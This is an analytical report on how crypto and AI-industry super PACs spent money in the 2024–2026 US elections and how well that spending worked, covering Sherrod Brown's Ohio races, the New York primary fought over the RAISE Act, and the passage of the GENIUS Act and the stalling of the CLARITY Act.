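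The 2024 win rate probably had the same explanation. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched, grades politicians from A to F, and Fairshake has used its grades to pick candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that 27 of the 39 candidates the group endorsed that year had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and another five had at least 75 percent. If each of those 32 had only the minimum chance, and the other seven were even bets, about 32 of the 39 (81 percent) would have won without help. Favourites usually do better than the minimum.

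### Where the 2026 money went

The table shows some of the industry's larger or more prominent bets, with figures from White and Grigera Naón.

| Race | Crypto spending | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million | Keep Jon Husted (Republican) and stop Brown | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million | Stop Dan Osborn (independent) | Won |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.3 million | Stop Juliana Stratton | Lost |
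| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million | Nominate Andy Barr | Won |
| Wisconsin, 1st House district | $1.9 million | Keep Bryan Steil (Republican) | Lost |
| Texas Senate | $1.4 million | Elect Ken Paxton (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $810,000 | Elect Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $700,000 | Elect Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |

Newer committees with a Republican agenda, including the Digital Freedom Fund, made the last three bets. Rogers called himself "not a big fan of Bitcoin" in 2017 but had changed his mind by 2024. Fairshake still spent more than $10 million supporting his opponent, Slotkin. Two years later another crypto committee backed Rogers, and he lost again. Steil's defeat may matter more to the industry than the amount spent on his race suggests, because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets.

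Crypto committees did better in primaries than in general elections. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64 percent, backed winners. Fairshake contested four competitive general elections and won only in Nebraska, and less than a fifth of its money in those races backed a winner. In the Illinois primaries, however, 90 percent of the crypto committees' money went into two races that they lost, according to White's *Issue 103*.

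### The Ohio test

Crypto committees spent against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, in two Senate races. In 2024 they spent $40.1 million and he lost by 3.6 points. In 2026 they spent $64 million and he won by 5.3. If the money decided the 2024 race, as Fairshake said it did, the much larger sum should have worked at least as well in 2026.

But a great deal else had changed:

- Donald Trump was on the ballot in 2024 and carried Ohio by 11.2 points. By 2026 his popularity had fallen so far that David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, called it the biggest factor in the race, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*.
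- Democrats gained nine Senate seats across the country. Voters were angry about tariffs and about a war with Iran that had raised fuel prices.
- Moreno was a newcomer in 2024. Husted had spent most of 25 years in state office, and AP's *Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats* (2026) described Brown attacking his ties to a bribery scandal at the statehouse and his support for AI data centres.
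- Brown was a sitting committee chairman in 2024 and a challenger in 2026, and he had softened his position on crypto in between.
- All sides together spent more than $500 million in 2026, so crypto supplied at most an eighth or so of the total.

In a 1994 paper, Steven Levitt compared House elections in which the same two candidates met more than once, to control for their personal strengths, and found that extra spending had an extremely small effect on the vote. This method can't be used for Brown's races in Ohio because he faced a different Republican each time.

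Comparing Brown with other Ohio Democrats removes some of the national swing. The state's Democratic candidates for the US House together lost by 13.1 points in 2024 and won by 3.1 in 2026, a swing of about 16 points. Brown's margin improved by only about 9 points, so he went from running 9.5 points ahead of them in 2024 to 2.2 points ahead in 2026.

That is what one would expect if $64 million of hostile advertising had hurt Brown, but also if he had lost the benefits of incumbency, or if many of the voters who switched to the Democrats in 2026 had already been voting for him. Husted got about 180,000 fewer votes than the Republican candidate for attorney general on the same day, while Brown got only about 15,000 more than the Democratic one. Many Republicans apparently abandoned Husted without voting for Brown. Attacks on both men could produce that result, but so could a bribery scandal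 and a third candidate on the ballot.

It is no easier to tell whether crypto's spending decided the 2024 result. Brown would have won if a little under 2 percent of voters had switched from Moreno to him. Advertising on that scale could conceivably have moved that many people, particularly when one of the candidates was new to them. But it is just as plausible that Moreno won because Trump carried the state by 11 points. The two elections together show that crypto's money cannot beat a well-known candidate in a bad year for the candidate it supports, but they don't show whether it changed the outcome in 2024.

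### Does outside spending change votes?

Research on campaigns gives reasons to doubt that election spending changes many votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 49 field experiments, most of which compared randomly chosen voters whom a campaign contacted with similar voters it did not contact. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaign contact did persuade voters in some primaries and ballot measures, where they cannot simply follow their party. Most of the experiments tested personal contact, such as canvassing, and few tested television advertising, which super PACs rely on.

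Television may do somewhat better. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined races from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that received different broadcasts. Advertising moved votes at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than in presidential contests, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Crypto's record fits both findings. The committees did best in primaries and worst where voters already knew both candidates, as in Ohio in 2026.

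Election spending might also influence the candidates who win. In a 2003 review of almost 40 studies, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that contributions usually had no detectable effect on how members of Congress voted. But the law limits what a committee may give a candidate, so those contributions were small, and the finding may not extend to a super PAC that can spend $40 million against one senator.

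Evidence on access points the other way. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who were also donors, but told only some offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) found that after the Supreme Court struck down bans on corporate election spending in 2010, states that had previously had such bans adopted policies more favourable to corporations. The study does not show whether the money elected new legislators or made existing ones more careful.

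### Threats that cost nothing

The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan proposed in 2013 that interest groups get much of their influence from money they never spend. Suppose a committee with $50 million tells ten senators that it will use the whole sum against anyone who opposes its bill. If all ten believe the threat and vote yes, the committee spends nothing, so its influence doesn't appear in spending records, and it can make the same threat next year.

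The threat works best on lawmakers who stand alone. If five of the ten senators vote no together, the committee has only $10 million to spend against each of them. Fairshake had this problem in September 2026, when half the Senate voted against advancing the CLARITY Act.

Several politicians became friendlier to crypto while Fairshake was still holding its money. In May 2026, Axios reported that the committee had $165 million and had not yet named its targets, which infuriated Republicans who wanted help. By then Brown's campaign said he accepted crypto as "a part of America's economy." Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat running for the Senate, had voted against two crypto bills in 2024, but his grade from Stand With Crypto rose from F to A within eight months in 2025. Republicans also noticed that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had become less sceptical.

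These shifts are better evidence of influence than any election result, but they don't prove it. Trump's victory and crypto's popularity with some younger voters also gave Democrats reasons to soften. Fear of the industry's spending had limits too, since Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee opposed the CLARITY Act by nine to two that same month. Votes by candidates the industry backed are weak evidence of influence. Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis, two Florida Republicans whom crypto's political committees helped in 2025 special elections, soon voted for both of the industry's main bills, but so did most other House Republicans.

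For a threat to change behaviour, politicians must also believe that cooperation will protect them. Fairshake damaged that belief in 2026. It spent more against Brown than before, although he had softened on crypto. It also spent $13.5 million to beat Osborn, who had spoken positively about crypto, because his opponent, Pete Ricketts, sat on the Banking Committee and had supported the CLARITY Act. A challenger could reasonably conclude that being friendly to crypto would not help against an incumbent who was already an ally of the industry.

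Visible spending also gives the target something to campaign on. Brown told supporters in *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat* (2026) that Ohio was "not for sale," and set a goal of raising $2.5 million that day in response to Fairshake's latest purchase. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressive candidates successfully attacked rivals over crypto ties in Democratic primaries. Voters in those contests were already suspicious of corporate money, so the tactic may work less well elsewhere.

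### What Fairshake says about 2026

Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, emphasised Nebraska, where he was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle." He also said that members of Congress would have to choose whether to protect consumers and jobs or fight progress. Before the results came in, Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, called the difference between crypto's position then and two years earlier "night and day."

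Alderoty has a point about the longer period. The industry's 2024 spending helped to elect members who later passed a stablecoin law, and crypto had far fewer supporters in Congress before then. But Fairshake cannot claim that its money removed Brown in 2024 and also attribute his return in 2026 to the national mood, because the mood was a factor in both elections and favoured the industry's candidate only in 2024.

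The committees still have money for another attempt. They spent about $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had raised, leaving about $90 million, more than the $64 million Fairshake had left at the end of 2024. Brown won only the last two years of JD Vance's old term, so he must run again in November 2028 to keep the seat.

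## Has election spending worked for the AI industry?

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, copied Fairshake's method and shares a strategist with it. Like Fairshake, it mostly backed candidates who were going to win, and it lost its biggest close race in November 2026. Part of the AI industry also funded a rival network, a kind of opposition crypto never faced. In Leading the Future's most expensive contest, a House primary in Manhattan, the candidate it opposed lost, but the seat went to a co-sponsor of the AI safety law that candidate had sponsored.

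### Fairshake's model with new donors

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 and said it had more than $100 million. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and the Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway joined them. In its announcement, quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, the network promised to "elect pro-innovation candidates at scale" and to oppose those who did not share its agenda. Its leaders complained of a "patchwork of regulation," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (2025), and wanted one federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

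Josh Vlasto, who leads the network with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. Chris Lehane, who was behind much of Coinbase's political work in 2024, had become head of global affairs at OpenAI and took part in early talks about shaping AI policy. The network also planned to grade candidates, as Stand With Crypto does, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025).

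Conway's involvement was more surprising. He had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in 2024, when it spent $12 million on advertising for Sherrod Brown's opponent just before Conway was due to discuss crypto legislation with Chuck Schumer. A year later he gave another $500,000 to a network that the same venture capitalists were funding.

Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. In October 2026, Leading the Future's backers added a committee called Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of White's tracker of federal filings, lists $80.8 million in donations to the super PACs. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50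 million of that, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, so these four donors supplied about 93 percent.

The network itself claimed a much larger total, more than $140 million, in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Donations to the nonprofit may explain some of the difference. It is also hard to trace where the money goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

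### Anthropic pays for the other side

Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, which support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Public First also opposes federal attempts to displace state AI laws without an adequate replacement.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 because, according to WYSU (2026), it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using either donation to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026), but the donations may still free other donors' money for elections by paying for public education those donors would otherwise have to fund. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to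 the network.

AI companies' leaders and investors have therefore funded both sides. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said that some OpenAI staff had donated to his group while the company's president was funding its rival, Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws.

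The networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), both want some rules, particularly to protect children online. Vlasto denies opposing state laws and says his group supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson accepts that federal law could override state laws if Congress dealt with the problem comprehensively. They mainly disagree about how much federal law should require before it overrides state laws.

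### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who will represent it.

Leading the Future made Bores its main target because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The following month, each side gave Transformer a poll. Public First's showed Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not, according to *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm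 race*.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. That was 42 percent of their spending on primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts spending by other committees that favour AI safety, and reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting him. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you."

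Neither network declared victory. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noticed that the statement didn't celebrate the result. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had helped him come within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Kovacevich thought Public First had also failed, because it had wanted to show it could elect a prominent advocate of AI regulation.

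Public First at least found the defeat useful for raising money. A week after the primary, it said it had raised more than $80 million in total, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited anger at the attacks on candidates like Bores (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

The result is weak evidence of how well either network's advertising worked. Bores lost even though more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him, so the attacks probably don't explain his defeat. Calvin's account is also doubtful, because the $19 million spent promoting Bores may have raised his poll numbers whether or not voters resented the attacks. Both sides advertised to the same voters in the same months, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

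The race is better evidence about deterrence. Kovacevich believes both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help. Other legislators saw a little-known assemblyman attract national attention and nearly win a seat in Congress, which went to another supporter of his law. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after openly criticising the super PACs. Neither result would have given a legislator considering an AI bill much to fear.

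### What happened in November

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. As of Sledge's analysis, published five days before the vote, only 5 percent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Crypto's committees put about $83 million, nearly half of their total, into competitive general elections, most of it in Ohio.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on corporate political spending, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. That may be why the companies held back. But advertising rarely changes many votes in general elections, so a careful strategist might have done the same even if AI had been popular.

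Leading the Future made one large exception, spending about $5.2 million through its committees on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina and sister of the late Senator Lindsey Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, had spent another $13 million trying to beat Andrews, according to *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026).

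The table shows how AI committees fared in the main competitive races. The figures come from White, except the one for South Carolina, which comes from her tracker. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two networks.

| Race | AI spending | Purpose | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million, Leading the Future | Elect Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
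| Michigan Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | $960,000, Public First | Nominate Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Re-elect Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | $509,000, Leading the Future | Nominate Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
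| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th House district | $600,000, Public First | Defeat Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, Public First | Nominate Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Six of the seven Republicans whom AI committees supported lost, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Public First supported Marques in Alabama and Leading the Future supported Graham, and both lost. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but the losses were largely part of a broader Republican defeat.

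Colorado was the safety side's clearest success. Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who beat Evans, had also received $977,000 of help in his primary from a committee funded by Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen. Ripple was one of Fairshake's three main donors, so some crypto money went towards electing a candidate whom AI safety groups supported.

AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, less than half of what crypto committees spent. White calculated that $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans, almost the reverse of crypto's split. But spending on the fight over Bores makes up more than half of the Democratic total, because money spent against one Democrat in a primary counts as helping the others. In other races, the committees divided their money fairly evenly between the parties.

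### What voters think of AI

AI committees copied Fairshake's practice of running ads about subjects other than its own industry. An American Mission ad in Texas called Republican House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but it never directly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

However, many voters already had an opinion of AI. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters said that its risks outweigh its benefits. Voters can hold that view without caring much about AI when they choose a candidate. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people how important different issues were, AI ranked 29th out of 39, although it had risen further than any other issue. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said in March that people were wary of the technology "but they don't know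 what to think yet" (Fortune, 2026).

Voters opposed data centres much more clearly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Places that hold such votes probably already have organised opposition, so the other 99 percent of the country may be less hostile, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. Data centres are easy to campaign against because people can see them, unlike a model's safety testing, and worry about their effect on electricity bills and water supplies.

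Voters also worried that AI would take jobs, and candidates raised its effect on children. Lasher promised on election night to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment," and the states suing OpenAI have made harm to teenagers central to their cases. Jobs and children each give a candidate a simple reason to oppose an AI company. Critics of crypto seldom had such a reason except in the months after a collapse.

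### Does money work best on issues few voters follow?

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that businesses usually get their way on issues that voters ignore and lose much of that advantage once voters pay attention. A legislator risks few votes by doing an industry a favour that constituents won't hear about. If Culpepper is right, the crypto industry's election spending should achieve more than the AI industry's, and the AI industry's should achieve least on data centres.

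Election results give little support to the idea that election spending works better when the industry's issue is obscure. Few voters were thinking about crypto in 2026, yet Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. AI committees also lost most of theirs, and the national swing against Republicans is enough to explain both records. An issue's obscurity doesn't make an advertisement about something else more persuasive.

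The idea better explains what legislators do after an election, or without one. New York's legislators agreed to weaken the RAISE Act in December 2025, when few voters knew about the act and Leading the Future had been running for four months. The network had named New York as one of the first states where it would operate, and Andreessen Horowitz was also backing a separate lobbying group there. The change could have been a quiet concession to a well-funded industry, but the governor may also have simply wanted New York's law to match California's. Public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

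AI money could be expected to do worst on data centres, and the little evidence available is consistent with this. Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who favour data centres, started advertising in mid-October and helped to pay for the campaign that failed in South Carolina. One defeat in a bad year for Republicans proves little, but the committee campaigned on the part of AI policy that voters disliked most, and Fairshake took care never to do the equivalent with crypto.

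Voters therefore pay attention to some parts of AI policy and not others. A voter who is furious about a data centre may know nothing about safety frameworks or preemption, and would then be unlikely to vote against a senator over a clause on either. Leading the Future may have more influence over the details of a federal AI law than its election results suggest, as long as public debate stays on data centres' use of electricity and water.

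Its rivals are trying to prevent that. Anthropic said it doubled its donation to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate" (Axios, 2026), so it is paying for the public attention that Culpepper thought weakened business. Leading the Future also drew some of that attention when Bores campaigned against its donors, whom he described as wanting "unbridled control over the American workforce" (NOTUS). Crypto had critics in Congress and among consumer groups, but no major crypto company spent tens of millions of dollars to make voters care about regulating crypto.

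### Leading the Future's own account

Leading the Future describes its spending as a way to fill Congress with allies. After the first primaries in March, its spokesman Jesse Hunt said three winners would be "champions for innovation in Congress" (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). Moffatt told Fox News that early successes had allowed the group to support more candidates who understood the need for a national AI framework.

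By July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. That 96 percent success rate in decided races has the same weakness as Fairshake's 91 percent. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that two of the three March winners, Gober and Jessica Steinmann, won their Texas primaries without a run-off, which means their races were never close. American Mission had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann. The third, Laurie Buckhout, lost in November after a pro-regulation group called the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. Jackson had received $1.4 million, more than the network spent supporting any other Democrat.

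A network can gain allies in Congress without changing any election results, though. A few hundred thousand dollars spent on a safe seat may earn the goodwill of someone who will hold it for twenty years, and this costs much less than winning a close race. White's win-rate analysis cannot detect this influence. Votes on AI bills in the new Congress might reveal it, but many of the members the network supported will be in the minority, because it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats.

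OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company's president is among the largest donors to Leading the Future's network. The group ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

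## Why did Congress pass one crypto law and block the next?

On July 17, 2025, the House passed both of the crypto industry's main bills. The Senate had already approved the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, and President Trump signed it the next day. The CLARITY Act, which covers crypto trading, went to the Senate, where it waited fourteen months before a motion to take it up failed 49 to 50. Trump and the industry supported both bills. CLARITY affected many more groups, and while its sponsors bargained with them, Trump's income from crypto became public and an election approached.

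### What a stablecoin issuer must do

A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, gives the customer a token and promises to return the dollar on request. The promise fails if the issuer invests the money badly or in something it cannot sell quickly. The *GENIUS Act* (2025) therefore requires an issuer to hold at least one dollar in reserve for every dollar of tokens. The issuer may keep the reserve only in safe assets such as cash, bank deposits it can withdraw on request, Treasury securities that mature within 93 days, and money market funds that hold such assets. It may not pledge or reuse the reserve, with a few exceptions such as raising cash to redeem tokens.

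Each month the issuer must publish the number of tokens outstanding and the make-up of its reserve. An accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens must also publish audited annual accounts. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserve.

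Issuers also got lighter treatment than banks in one respect. Banks' usual capital standards do not apply to issuers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). Regulators write separate capital rules for them, and the act forbids requiring more capital than an issuer needs to keep operating.

### Who supervises issuers, and which state laws give way

Only an approved issuer may create these tokens in the United States. Anyone else who knowingly does so can be imprisoned for up to five years. A bank can issue them through a subsidiary supervised by the bank's usual regulator. Other companies can apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks.

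A company outside the banking system with no more than $10 billion in tokens may choose a state regulator instead. The state's rules must be "substantially similar" to the federal ones, and the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must all agree that they are. Unless it gets a waiver, an issuer that outgrows the limit must either move to joint state and federal supervision within 360 days or stop issuing new tokens until it is back under the limit.

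Congress also avoided the worst feature of New York's BitLicense, which let the regulator control its own deadline. A federal regulator has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and, if not, what is missing. It must decide on a complete application within 120 days, and if it misses that deadline, the application is approved automatically. It can reject an application only if the applicant's plans are unsafe or unsound, and it must explain how the applicant could fix them.

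The act's preemption clauses mainly stop states from deciding who may do business. A federally approved issuer needs no state licence. An issuer that one state has approved under certified rules can operate in other states without their licences, and their laws apply to it only to the extent that they would apply to a federal issuer. State consumer protection law otherwise survives, so a state can still sue an issuer for cheating its residents, and customers can still sue for damages.

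The act gave regulators until July 18, 2026, to write the detailed rules. The OCC published its main rule on October 21, three months late, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). It covers reserves, redemption, capital, applications and supervision, but the OCC has left money-laundering and sanctions rules to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. The rule takes effect on January 18, 2027, the latest possible effective date for the act itself. Exchanges may sell tokens from unapproved issuers until July 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*. The law is evidence of what Congress would pass, but it is too early to know whether it protects anyone.

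### What the CLARITY Act would do

CLARITY would settle when a token counts as a security, the question that divided judges in the SEC's lawsuits. The Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) summarises the July 2026 Senate version, which would treat most tokens as commodities and have the CFTC oversee the exchanges that trade them. If a token's value depended on the work of its founders or managers, the SEC would still require disclosures when they sold it and every six months afterwards. Tokenised versions of ordinary securities would remain securities.

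Under CLARITY, the start-up building a file-storage network could sell its 50 million tokens at $1 each to the general public without full registration, because a new exemption would cover at least $50 million a year for four years, up to a total of $200 million. It would publish the required disclosures, and its tokens could trade on exchanges registered with the CFTC. Once the founders had finished their work, they could certify this and stop reporting. The bill would also stop the SEC from calling a token a security if a court had made a final ruling that it was not. That clause would probably protect XRP, the token of Ripple, a Fairshake donor.

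The bill would displace more state law than its sponsors' summary suggests. It would override some state securities requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) adds that the CFTC would have exclusive jurisdiction over the exchanges, brokers and dealers registered with it. States could still sue for fraud, manipulation and other violations. New York would probably lose the power to require a BitLicense from a registered exchange, though a court might have to decide. Oregon would find it harder to bring another case like its 2025 suit against Coinbase over unregistered securities. According to DeFi Rate, the House version had similar effects because it exempted digital commodities from state securities laws.

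The House passed its version of the CLARITY Act by 294 to 134, only 14 fewer votes in favour than the 308 that GENIUS received the same day. Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote* reported that all 13 Republicans on the committee and two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, supported the bill in May 2026. In September, 49 senators voted to take up the bill, all of them Republicans.

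### The president's crypto income

The GENIUS Act only weakly addresses officials profiting from crypto. It states that existing ethics rules forbid members of Congress and senior executive officials from issuing a stablecoin while in office. It doesn't name the president, though he must report stablecoin holdings above $5,000. Trump had launched his own memecoin, a token with little purpose beyond trading, days before he took office. In 2025 World Liberty Financial, his family's crypto company, launched a stablecoin called USD1. Eighteen Senate Democrats still voted for the act.

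A year later the amounts were much larger. Trump reported more than $1.4 billion in income for 2025 from his family's crypto ventures, about 45 percent of it (around $630 million) from the memecoin (Grigera Naón, *Clarity Act odds soar as Trump approves new ethics provisions*, 2026). In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who had long supported the industry, said that nobody would vote for CLARITY without an ethics provision (Stocktwits, *Senate Unveils 309-Page CLARITY Act, But Ethics Deadlock Could Sink Thursday’s Vote*, 2026).

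Republicans' offers improved as the vote approached:

- **May 2026:** The committee's draft had no ethics restrictions on officials' crypto businesses.
- **July 22:** Officials and their spouses could not issue or sponsor a token for payment. Only the US attorney general, whom the president appoints, could enforce the ban, and it would expire on January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends.
- **September 13:** The ban became permanent and state attorneys general could enforce it. Officials with at least $15,000 of equity in companies that earn most of their revenue from issuing crypto would have to sell it or put it in a blind trust.

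The last offer was a large concession. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had thought state enforcement was very unlikely to be the basis for a compromise, because it would almost certainly lead to lawsuits against the administration. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican and the bill's most persistent sponsor, said Trump had approved the new text and that Democrats should "take yes for an answer."

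Democrats had reasons to hesitate. Republicans released the bill's text, with more than 120 changes, less than 48 hours before the vote. According to Grigera Naón, the ban covered officials' spouses but not their adult children, and Trump's son Eric had co-founded a publicly traded Bitcoin mining company. Progressives led by Elizabeth Warren argued that the bill would still let the president add to his crypto profits.

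But these objections don't fully explain the vote, which was only on whether to begin debate. Democrats could have tried to amend the ethics clause and still blocked the bill later, because ending debate on the bill itself would also have taken 60 votes. Refusing to begin debate makes more sense if they also wanted to deny Trump a victory seven weeks before an election, or expected to win that election and then write a better bill.

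### The banks' objection

Banks fund much of their lending with deposits that pay little interest. If stablecoins paid more, customers might move their money. The GENIUS Act therefore barred stablecoin issuers from paying interest to holders, but it left exchanges free to do so.

Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 of a stablecoin on an exchange. The issuer invests the reserve in Treasury bills paying 4 percent and earns $400 a year. The issuer is not allowed to pay the customer interest, but it can pay the exchange $300 for attracting holders, and the exchange can pass on $200 as a "reward." A customer whose bank account pays nothing has a good reason to switch. The dollars may return to the banking system when the issuer buys the bills, but they won't necessarily go back to the bank that lost them or cost banks as little as before.

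According to Ostroff and Sommerfield (2026), in *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote*, the American Bankers Association and others pressed senators to close this gap through CLARITY. The Senate's July text would have partly closed it. Exchanges could not have paid customers simply for holding stablecoins, or in any way economically equivalent to bank interest. They could still have rewarded activity such as making payments or joining a loyalty programme, and based the reward on the customer's balance and how long the customer had held it. A loyalty reward that grows with balance and time looks very much like interest. The SEC, CFTC and Treasury would have had a year to write rules explaining the difference, so neither banks nor exchanges could be sure which rewards would be allowed.

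The dispute with banks over stablecoin rewards was still unresolved when the Senate voted, as Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026) noted. But the banks probably did not defeat the bill directly. Four Republicans voted no, and even if banks had persuaded all of them, winning them back would have produced only 53 votes. The bill also needed at least seven Democrats, whose main public complaint was about Trump. The banks' opposition probably hurt the bill more by using up time. Senate negotiators were already working on limits to stablecoin rewards in January 2026, and The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) listed the fight with banks and concerns about illicit finance among the past year's setbacks.

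GENIUS had given the banks more of what they wanted. Besides banning issuers from paying interest, it let banks issue stablecoins through their own subsidiaries. It also made it difficult for large retailers and social media companies to compete with them. A public company whose main business is not finance can issue a stablecoin only with the unanimous approval of the same three officials who judge state rules. The banks' willingness to accept a law that limited their competitors is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation.

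### Senator Gillibrand changes her vote

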